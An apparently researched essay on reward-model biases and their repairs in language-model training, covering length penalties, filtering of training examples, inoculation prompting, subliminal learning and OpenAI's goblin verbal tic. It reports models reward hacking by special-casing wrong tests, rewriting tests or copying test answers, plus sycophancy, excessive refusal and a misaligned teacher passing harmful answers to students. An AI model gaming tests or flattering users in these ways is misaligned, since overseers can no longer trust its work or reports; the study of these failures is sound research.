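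An audit score is a reasonable guide for choosing among reward models, even though it is a poor guarantee that a policy trained against any one of them will behave well. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation with policy results of 0.75 when the policy chose the best of several samples and 0.61 after reinforcement learning.

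### A length penalty in real training

The main experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* tests whether any of this happens to a language model. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response and tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value and 600 steps per run. They then tested the trained models on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and on trivia questions (TriviaQA), for which the model had to give its best guess and the probability that it was right.

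| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence for correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned under pushback | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

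With the larger penalty, the policy wrote shorter responses, got more trivia questions wrong and stated more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

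The mechanism is plausible. Reward models give lower scores to correct answers that contain hedges, as the same group's work on erasure showed, and a length penalty adds to the pressure on the policy to drop them. This reward model has many other flaws that the policy could exploit. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* tested 17 candidate attributes on it and found 10 that it rewarded but a stronger AI judge disfavoured, including invented quotations from named officials.

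However, the result is better evidence that the penalty did harm than that confidence replaced length. The gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, from 24 to 43, but only 4 of those points came from higher confidence. The other 15 came from lower accuracy. The researchers did not measure whether the reward favoured confidence more strongly on the trained policy's responses, which would have been a more direct test. The drop in accuracy also varied a lot between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% for accuracy at λ = 8.

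The size of the penalty matters too. Unpenalised training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers capped them at 256 tokens during training. The penalty of 4 brought the average to 188, about where the model started, and its effects on confidence and calibration were at or near the edge of statistical significance. Only the penalty of 8 did clear harm, and it pushed length well below the starting point. In terms of the small model above, it replaced a preference for long responses with a preference for short ones. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the weaker results at the penalty of 4 to having only four seeds. They may be right, but the experiment does not show that removing just the existing length bias would have been harmful.

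Sycophancy did not change significantly. The test measured how often the policy abandoned a correct answer after the user questioned it. The untrained model already did so 65% of the time, which left limited room for an increase.

Some evidence suggests that a length penalty would affect other kinds of sycophancy. The same researchers analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts by people who asked whether they had behaved badly and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. All else being equal, a length penalty would therefore tend to favour endorsement. But the researchers found no reliable link between length and the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts.

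In another study, the policy moved in nearly the opposite direction. As Lamparth and colleagues recount, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of length penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The policies' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal. Miao and colleagues gave examples of this but did not compare the refusal rate with that of an unpenalised policy. If both findings hold up, developers who penalise length can't easily predict which bias to watch for next.

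### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two existing repairs for length bias. One was nulling, the erasure method from *One Bias After Another*. The other was the calibration method of Huang and colleagues, which subtracts the overall trend in scores as length increases. The tests used the same five reward models and selected the response that each model scored highest out of 64 for each prompt.

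Calibration removed the length bias in the pooled data but not within prompts. A policy only chooses among responses to the same prompt, so the pooled figure describes comparisons that it never makes. Some prompts call for longer responses than others, and a trend fitted across all prompts mixes this difference with the reward model's preference for length. After calibration, four of the five reward models favoured shorter responses on general instructions, but all five favoured longer ones on grade-school maths problems.

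The next table shows how the selected responses changed. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares two responses to each of a set of general instructions and a formula adjusts the win rate for response length. A rate above 50% means the repaired reward model picked better responses than the original model did.

| Reward model | Win rate, nulling | Win rate, calibration | Maths accuracy, original | Maths, nulling | Maths, calibration |
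|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 54.4% | 50.4% | 32.8% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 46.2% | 48.7% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.5% | 50.1% | 68.3% | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 51.7% | 48.2% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.8% | 51.2% | 65.8% | 65.7% | 66.2% |

Nulling does fairly well here. It improved the choices of four reward models on general instructions and did no real harm on maths. Its one clear failure was with the Allen Institute model, which had slightly favoured shorter responses before the repair. Nulling almost removed that preference, and the model's choices got worse. Calibration made two models' choices significantly worse and two others' significantly better, all by less than two points, although it looked like a success on the pooled data.

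These results support the claim that an audit can miss failures, but they are not evidence of substitution, because the researchers measured no bias other than length. The two calibration failures could be overcorrection. The win rate is also an imperfect measure of quality. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that asking one model for longer or shorter answers moved its length-adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%. Choosing the best of 64 responses is also a cruder form of optimisation than training a policy.

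### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing biases in reward models or in training on preferences to see how often developers check for substitution. None reported enough to certify a clean success. Five, including the two re-tested corrections, showed true quality falling in at least one setting. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure a full list of other biases, and the remaining thirteen did not measure or isolate the effect on policy quality.

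The survey establishes only that the published record is not enough to tell how common substitution is. The twelve works with better policies may well contain clean successes, since the lack of a measurement for a second bias doesn't mean there was one. Their results are at least encouraging about quality.

Park and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward implied by the trained policy can look nearly unrelated to length on the original comparisons, but on the trained policies' own responses, length still explained 19–37% of the reward's variance in 11 of 12 penalised settings. In one summarisation setting, the penalty lowered the policy's win rate from about 56% to 45%.

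Bu and colleagues (2025) compared a uniform correction for length bias with one that varies by prompt. A policy trained on length-balanced data, the uniform correction, won 25% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 45%. Its answers shrank to 125 tokens, from 198 before reinforcement learning. Their own method still counts length when a question needs a long answer. That policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, with answers of 228 tokens instead of 261. Both results come from single runs judged by GPT-4o, but they suggest that some of the damage comes from removing the reward for length where length was useful.

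### Earlier forms of the problem

Image classification researchers found this problem before language model researchers did. Li and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers that used shortcuts, such as recognising a type of car by the background or by an object next to it. When they corrected for one shortcut, errors caused by the other increased. They called this the Whac-a-Mole effect.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a simple linear model to work out when suppressing one shortcut causes errors from another. Each image contains a core feature, the car, and several shortcuts, including the background and another object. Features that point to the right label add their strength to a total, and misleading ones subtract theirs. The classifier is right if the total is positive. Suppose the car has a strength of 1, the background 2 and the object 1.5. If only the object misleads, the total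 is 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the answer is right. If the classifier is then trained to ignore backgrounds, the total drops to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the answer is wrong. The classifier gives the object no more weight than before, but the background no longer offsets it.

In the same model, ignoring the background helps when both shortcuts mislead, raising the total from −2.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst group of images never falls as training covers more shortcuts, and that it is enough to cover shortcuts until the core feature outweighs the remaining ones. In simulations that matched the model's assumptions, 98.4% of the predicted losses for particular groups occurred. When only half of the training images had their shortcuts randomised, 35% occurred.

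This guarantee probably doesn't carry over to learned rewards. A shortcut in an image has a fixed strength because the classifier can't alter the image, but a policy writes its own responses and can keep adding whatever still raises the reward. Covering the largest biases may therefore be enough when a reward model grades fixed text but not when it trains a policy.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models an agent whose reward includes only some of the attributes people care about. When the attributes compete for limited resources, the agent takes resources from the ones the reward omits, and true utility eventually falls as optimisation continues. The paper's example is a recommendation system that maximises clicks and so spreads clickbait and misinformation. Penalising one bias does not restore any omitted attribute to the reward, so the paper's theory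 gives no reason to expect it to solve this problem.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that if nobody can write down all the attributes, designers should keep adjusting the reward in response to what the agent does. Penalising biases one by one is one such adjustment. Lamparth and colleagues warn that each round can create the bias that the next round has to fix. These positions are compatible because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's adjustments respond to the agent's behaviour, whereas most benchmarks in the survey score fixed responses.

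### Setting the limit on the policy itself

Shapira and colleagues take the policy as their starting point. They look for a policy that agrees with users' errors no more often than the reference policy does. Among all such policies, they choose the one closest to π*, the policy that ordinary training would produce:

minimise KL(π, π*) subject to E_π[A] ≤ E_ref[A].

Training with their penalty on agreement produces this policy. The penalty looks like the subtraction that opened this section, but its size comes from the policy's behaviour rather than from a regression on audit data.

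The two repairs give different results in the earlier example, where a few agreeing responses score very high but the averages are equal. A regression gives agreement a weight of zero, so the audit-based repair subtracts nothing, and at β = 1 the trained policy still agrees 73% of the time. The policy-based repair subtracts about 0.98 from every agreeing response, which brings the rate of agreement back to 50%.

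The guarantee covers only how often the policy agrees. Subtracting the same amount from the score of every agreeing response does not change which of them the policy favours. In the example, the share of agreeing responses with the very high score rises from one in ten under the reference policy to about three in four after training and repair. If those responses score so highly because of lavish praise, customers will get much more of it.

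Penalising one bias can also change others. In the Gaussian version of the support example, keeping average agreement at its reference level requires a penalty of 0.62 per standard deviation. This raises a feature that has a correlation of −0.4 with agreement, perhaps bluntness, by 0.25 standard deviations compared with unrepaired training. Choosing the policy closest to π* keeps the overall change small, but that change can still include something the designers dislike.

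The repair also depends on its agreement detector. If the detector misses replies that leave a customer's error unmentioned, the penalty makes those replies more rewarding relative to replies that openly agree with the error.

As evidence that such penalties work, Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a sycophancy score from the reward and selected the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses. With one reward model, selecting from more responses made feedback on poems more sycophantic without the penalty and less sycophantic with it. With another, selection already reduced sycophancy, and the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure the quality of the selected responses or any other bias, so the penalty may have reduced sycophancy without causing other problems, or it may have replaced sycophancy with another bias.

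## Deleting the unwanted behaviour from the training examples

Developers can collect responses, discard those that show the unwanted behaviour and train on the rest. This requires only a yes-or-no judgement of each response, whereas a penalty on agreement requires a score for how strongly each reply agrees. Developers can filter the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, which often come from another model or an earlier version of the policy. They can also filter during reinforcement learning, so that the policy learns only from those of its own responses that pass.

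In theory a perfect filter is enough. If a policy learns to imitate its own filtered responses exactly, it ends up with

π_filtered(y | x) = π(y | x) / P(acceptable | x)

for every acceptable response y, and probability zero for the rest. But real training stops well short of exact imitation. A model picks up general habits from a limited number of examples, and those habits depend on everything in the examples, including the reasoning, the style and any behaviour that resembles the banned kind without meeting the filter's definition. Style alone can spread a long way, as when OpenAI's models developed a fascination with goblins.

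### Dropping an example and penalising it

Many reinforcement learning methods have the policy write several responses to the same prompt, then compute each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose the support assistant writes five replies to the customer who is wrong about his warranty. One corrects him and earns a reward of 1. Another endorses his mistake and also earns 1, because the reward is flawed. The other three are useless and earn 0. The table shows the advantages under different treatments of the endorsing reply.

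| Treatment | Correcting reply | Endorsing reply | Each useless reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Drop it | +0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Subtract 1 from its reward | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Subtract 2 from its reward | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Dropping the endorsing reply gives the policy no signal against endorsing. Endorsements may still become rarer, because training makes the correcting reply more likely and probabilities sum to one. But if the filter misses a high-scoring reply that leaves the mistake unmentioned, training makes that reply more likely and reinforces whatever it has in common with open endorsement. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that using true labels to screen out every hack did not reliably prevent hacking, because closely related behaviour stayed in the training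 data.

Dropping flagged examples does less harm than penalising them when the detector makes mistakes. If the detector flags a good reply, dropping it loses one training example, while penalising it teaches the policy to avoid good replies of that kind. A penalty can also push the policy towards a different bias, as the length penalty may have done. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no way to penalise a reply, since its examples only show what to imitate.

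### A reward hacker trained on honest answers

In 2025, researchers tested how much unwanted behaviour a model can still learn after a filter removes every example of it. They used training examples that contained no hacks to try to produce a reward hacker, a model that exploits flaws in the reward instead of doing the task.

They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems together with the tests for each solution. One test in each problem was wrong. For example, a function that finds the smallest of three numbers had to return 20 when given 10, 20 and 0. Code could pass such a test only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. The experiment had four steps:

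1. The researchers added an instruction to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing a wrong one, and warned the model that otherwise it would earn no reward. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten solutions per problem, selected ones that a language model judged honest, and filtered out any remaining hacks. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples. One version of the training prompts kept the instruction, and the other left it out.
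4. They measured hacking on new problems of the same kind, with and without the instruction.

The model hacked less than before when the training prompts kept the instruction, but significantly more when they left it out, even though every example ended in an honest solution.

The examples also contained the model's reasoning. The model mentioned the tests in half of these traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one, it considered a workaround for the wrong tests before deciding to write the correct logic. But when the researchers sampled ten traces at random, they judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

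### Why honest examples can raise or lower hacking

The researchers also trained three larger models on the examples from GPT-4o-mini, without the instruction. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked at high rates before this training. In every model, leaving the instruction out produced more hacking than keeping it in.

A small calculation with the support assistant can reproduce this pattern. Suppose the assistant endorses the customer's mistake in 50% of the replies where it considers what he would like to hear, and in 5% of its other replies. When it is told to please customers, it considers this in 60% of its replies and endorses the mistake in 32% of all replies. The company deletes every reply that endorses the mistake. The assistant still considered what the customer would like to hear in 44% (0.30/0.68) of the remaining replies.

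The company then trains the model on these replies without the instruction. Suppose the model learns to consider pleasing the customer as often as this happens in the replies, but the link between considering it and endorsing the mistake stays the same.

| Model and examples | Considers pleasing, before → after | Endorses the mistake, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely considers it; examples written under the instruction | 10% → 44% | 9.5% → 25% |
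| Usually considers it; same examples | 80% → 44% | 41% → 25% |
| Rarely considers it; its own examples, no instruction | 10% → 5.5% | 9.5% → 7.5% |

Training on the same examples makes one model worse and another better, depending on each model's starting point. The last row shows ordinary filtering, which works as intended because deleting endorsements also deletes much of the reasoning that led to them.

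The assumption about the link matters a great deal because enough training should break the link and eliminate endorsements. No example contains reasoning about pleasing the customer followed by an endorsement of his mistake. One reader of the results predicted that longer training would eventually push hacking below its original rate. Another suggested that the link might survive for a while because a model's reasoning may be easier to change than its final answers, and its answers tend to follow its reasoning.

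### Objections to the experiment

Some readers questioned the filter, and one said it might favour problems that are hard to hack, where a model can do little more than talk about a hack. The researchers replied that with ten attempts per problem they could often find an honest solution even where hacking was common. For instance, if the model hacks a problem 90% of the time, ten independent attempts include at least one honest solution 65% of the time. This only partly answers the objection, because the filter still drops the problems with the highest hacking rates more often.

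Another reader doubted that the language model judge had caught every hack. The researchers had read many of the 146 examples themselves and searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test". They found and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and they didn't need a judge to identify the hack.

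A third objection concerned the researchers' report that honest examples without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. The ordinary training had kept the instruction, so the model could have learned to hack only when told to. Training on hacks without the instruction is the fairer comparison, and it produced the most hacking.

The most important missing test is training on the code alone. Several readers asked for it, and the researchers agreed it would be valuable. Without it, nobody can be sure that the reasoning causes the effect. The results from the larger models suggest that something readable in the examples causes it, since hidden quirks of GPT-4o-mini would probably not transfer to those models.

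Readers also disagreed about what the result means. The researcher who suggested the experiment saw it as evidence that reward strengthens whatever computation led to a rewarded answer. A critic replied that training pushes the model towards the easiest way of producing the same text, which may differ from the computation that originally produced it. Since the reasoning was part of the text, the experiment cannot show which view is right.

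The researchers consider it almost certain that this mechanism is not why leading models hack today. It required a deliberate mismatch between the prompts used to write the examples and those used for training. Their broader concern is that if some other training procedure makes a model think about hacking more often, hacking could increase no matter how well the reward detects it. The labels in this experiment were already free of flaws.

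### Traits that survive in lists of numbers

Reasoning about tests is visible, so a stricter filter could remove it. But Cloud and colleagues found a case, which they called subliminal learning, where the examples contain nothing a reader would recognise as related to the trait.

In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They delete every output that contains more than numbers and separators, fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students based on GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. A misaligned teacher also produced students that gave harmful answers,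 even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on shared starting weights. In simplified form, let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + δ, where δ is a small change that includes the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. A small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and δ is

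δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves towards the teacher or stays where it is, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. The argument doesn't apply if the two models start from unrelated weights.

Developers often train a model on its own filtered outputs, which automatically meets the condition of a shared base. In the experiment with honest code, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the examples and learned from them, and the effect was strongest there. The researchers thought subliminal learning might explain the difference.

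Later work disagrees about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model's weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt.

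Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. Transfer therefore requires neither LoRA nor a shared base model, although a shared base helps a great deal. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control student, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When their architectures differed, only 14% did, with a median increase of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of preferences for three animals in either direction between two larger models, OLMo and Qwen.

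Part of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues built artificial lists that matched the number frequencies in the teacher's output but were otherwise random. These lists preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. A filter that checks one list at a time would miss this signal because it is spread across the whole dataset. In other models the signal is more concentrated. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that removed most of the transfer by ignoring the few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens.

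Testing students only for the teacher's exact trait may also miss the problem. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to express related traits as well as the teacher's own. Still, most of this research uses simple preferences, such as favourite animals. It shows that a content filter can fail completely, but provides little evidence of how often an objective as complex as sycophancy would pass through one.

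### A leak of one per cent

Ordinary filters also let some of the banned behaviour through. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters, using a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model edits two files, one containing the puzzle and its solution, the other containing the test. It can solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the puzzle or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

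The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. o4-mini sometimes cheated without being asked to when it could not find a solution. Filtering by test result could not remove these attempts because cheating made them pass.

Khalifa and colleagues then trained open models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for passing the test. Only two of eight models learned to cheat without first imitating the o4-mini examples. After imitating them, some models that had not cheated before began to do so within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on over 96% of puzzles, but Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

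One of those smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B, reached about 80% when hacks made up 5% or more of a fixed set of 2,000 examples. In two other small models, a 5% share led to less cheating than 10% or 20%. So no single share is safe for every model, but a smaller share generally causes less cheating or takes longer to cause it.

The cheating also changed form on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Models typically copied the answers from the visible tests into their code instead of rewriting the tests, so a filter that looked only for rewritten tests would have missed this cheating. The share of passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

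The best evidence for filtering comes from Khalifa and colleagues, who also tried removing every hack from the o4-mini examples before training. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the reward still had the same loophole. The model solved about 78% of puzzles honestly, the highest share in any condition.

The two filters worked on different material, which accounts for the apparent conflict with the experiment on honest code. Nobody had told o4-mini to exploit the tests, so deleting its few hacks probably deleted most of the reasoning about hacking too. The GPT-4o-mini examples came from a model that had been told to hack, and the researchers then removed the instruction that explained its reasoning.

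Penalties worked almost as well. A detected hack received a reward of 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 instead of 1, and larger reductions suppressed cheating faster. Even with the largest penalty, a detected hack earned more than an honest failure, which earned 0, but the model cheated less than 20% of the time and kept improving at the puzzles. On HumanEval, the largest penalty cut cheating from 38% to 15%. Telling the model not to tamper with the test also reduced cheating but badly damaged its performance, and under the stricter wording it stopped solving puzzles altogether.

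Of the two successful repairs, filtering requires a reliable check of every example once, before training, while the penalty requires a detector that runs throughout training. Both are easy in this environment because a program can verify the arithmetic and compare the files. They would be harder for sycophancy, because the developers would need to know whether each user is right.

### Changing the prompt instead of the examples

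If a mismatch between prompts can turn honest examples into training for hacking, the opposite mismatch might help prevent it. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) developed such a method, called recontextualization. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes the method as generating answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then training on those answers under prompts that permit it.

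In the support example, suppose an assistant told to be candid considers pleasing the customer in only 2% of its replies, compared with the usual 60% when it is told to please customers. The company then trains the model on the candid replies, but under the instruction to please customers. If the model learns to copy the 2%, then by the earlier arithmetic its rate of endorsing mistakes under that instruction falls from 32% to about 6%, without the company deleting any examples or changing the reward.

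Inoculation prompting is useful when developers cannot get training examples free of the unwanted behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, change the training prompts to ask explicitly for that behaviour, then leave the request out when people use the model. To inoculate against reward hacking, for example, the prompt asks for code that works only on the provided tests. In four settings, this reduced how much of the unwanted behaviour the model learned without substantially reducing how much it learned of the intended task.

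Prompts that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training also protected better against it. A likely reason is that training on an example of a behaviour raises its log-odds with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that behaviour. If the support assistant endorses mistakes 5% of the time, an endorsing example has a strength of 0.95. If an instruction to flatter customers raises the rate to 90%, the same example has a strength of only 0.10. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training should change the model's general behaviour less.

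Khalifa and colleagues tested the method in reinforcement learning by telling models about the loophole during training. Two models cheated nearly 100% of the time with that hint in the prompt and hardly at all without it. But the share of honest solutions fell early in training and recovered only partly, so filtering and penalties gave better results. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes the protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning as only partial. Anthropic has nevertheless used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

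Inoculated models can still misbehave when prompts resemble those used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines a related method, in which the training prompts make insecure code acceptable by saying it is for educational purposes. GPT-4.1 models trained this way looked aligned in standard tests, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test prompt had a similar educational framing.

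The trigger may depend more on wording than on meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) studies a variant that marks bad examples with an invented word. Even prompts that negated the marked instruction often brought the misbehaviour back, though the strength of the effect varied between training runs. If a support company trained its assistant with the prompt "tell customers what they want to hear", the prompt "never tell customers what they want to hear" might therefore also produce flattery. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes using the inoculation prompt only on examples that contain the unwanted trait, and giving clean examples neutral prompts, unrelated statements or negated versions of the instruction. Fewer prompts then trigger the trait, but developers must know which examples are clean, as they must for filtering.

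## Withdrawing a reward after the model has learned from it

Filtering examples and correcting a reward change what a model will learn next, but they do not undo what it has already learned. A habit that a policy learned from a flawed reward can stay in its weights after the reward is corrected, and can pass to the next model when developers reuse the policy's responses as training data.

Neither way involves a proxy. If the support assistant still flatters customers after the repair, its developers might search the corrected reward for a proxy for agreement, even though the reward is fine and the flattery is left over from earlier training.

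### Why the habit stays

Suppose the assistant endorses customers' mistakes in 5% of its replies, and a flawed reward gives those replies one extra point. At β = 0.5, optimal training multiplies the odds of endorsing by 7.4, which raises the rate to 28%. The company then notices the flaw and removes the extra point, so replies that endorse a mistake earn the same score as replies that correct it.

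The effect of further training depends on the reference policy, which would now normally be the assistant that endorses 28% of the time. The corrected reward does not favor a different rate and the drift penalty discourages change, so the optimum is still 28%. If the company measures drift from the original assistant instead, the optimum is 5%, but training on the corrected reward then has to restore everything else the company wanted to keep from the first round. The remaining option is to subtract a point from endorsing replies for a while.

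The route through data can be worked out in a similar way. Let p₀ be how often a model would use some verbal tic if nothing encouraged it, f the share of its training examples that the previous model wrote, and m the factor by which the reward multiplies the tic. If the new model copies its examples exactly and the tic is rare, its rate is

p_next = m × [f × p + (1 − f) × p₀],

where p is the previous model's rate. The tic keeps growing from one model to the next if m × f is greater than 1. With p₀ = 0.1%, f = 0.5 and m = 3, three successive models use it in 0.3%, 0.6% and 1.05% of responses. If the developers then withdraw the reward, m falls to 1, but the next model still uses the tic in 0.58% of responses, nearly six times the natural rate. After that the excess halves with each model.

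### The goblins

Something like this happened publicly with OpenAI's models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why ChatGPT began to fill its metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

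The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and some users said the word turned up in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. This time the company found that the mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, which came with an instruction to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. By these figures, Nerdy responses had on average about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses.

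During training, a separate reward had encouraged the Nerdy style. The company compared responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward scored the responses with those words higher. That is good evidence that the reward made creature words more common, but it doesn't show whether the reward favored the words themselves. The responses containing them may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored that playfulness instead. Replacing "goblin" with a plain noun and scoring the response again would have distinguished between these explanations.

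The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature words also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. One would expect equal proportional increases if training had strengthened a single tendency that all settings share. Adding the same amount to a rare word's log-odds under every prompt multiplies its frequency by the same factor everywhere, so the word stays far more common under the prompt that already favoured it.

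OpenAI also describes the second route. Rewarded responses contained the tic, so the model produced it more often, and some of its responses then became examples for supervised fine-tuning. The company found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", which a filter for the two original words would have missed. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

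### Three repairs and one instruction

In March 2026 the company retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. Roughly the same decline would have happened without any change to the model, since total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds if Nerdy users had simply moved to the default personality. For later training, the company removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples with creature words.

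GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did when not using that personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it does not test the completed repair. Its fine-tuning data is one likely source of the habit. The flawed reward may be another, since OpenAI does not say whether it was still in use for part of GPT-5.5's training. The most important result would come from a model trained from the start with both the reward removed and the data filtered, but OpenAI's account has no figures for such a model.

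For GPT-5.5 itself, the company fell back on an instruction in the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. The instruction, which appeared twice, told the model never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. The habit was still visible where the instruction was absent. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, a site where users compare models, which had no such instruction and saw GPT-5.5's creature words in its own traffic.

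Nobody had removed the goblin habit by the time GPT-5.5 learned it, so it could persist without another feature acting as a proxy.

### Goblins under controlled conditions

We cannot tell from OpenAI's account how much of the spread came from the reward and how much from reused data. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied part of this question in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, using two open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Without using a reward, they fine-tuned the models to imitate answers that all mentioned a goblin. The questions were ordinary, and the system prompt was always the same. They then counted mentions of goblins under other prompts.

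How far the habit spread to other prompts depended heavily on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the smaller model mentioned goblins in 56% of responses under that prompt and 39% under others. When the researchers trained with the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt instead, the habit hardly spread, and the rate under the training prompt was 62 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts.

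A difference in measurement may explain why this result seems to contradict OpenAI's. Zhao and colleagues subtracted one percentage from another, whereas OpenAI compared relative growth. A rise from one response in 10,000 to one in 250 is a fortyfold increase that users of a popular chatbot would notice, but it is only 0.39 percentage points.

The effect of training history is more interesting for the goblin case. Some models received a first round of goblin training with no system prompt, then a second round under a specific prompt. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins, averaged over three choices of the second prompt.

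| Training | Under the second-round prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First round only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second round only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both rounds | 72.8% | 68.0% |

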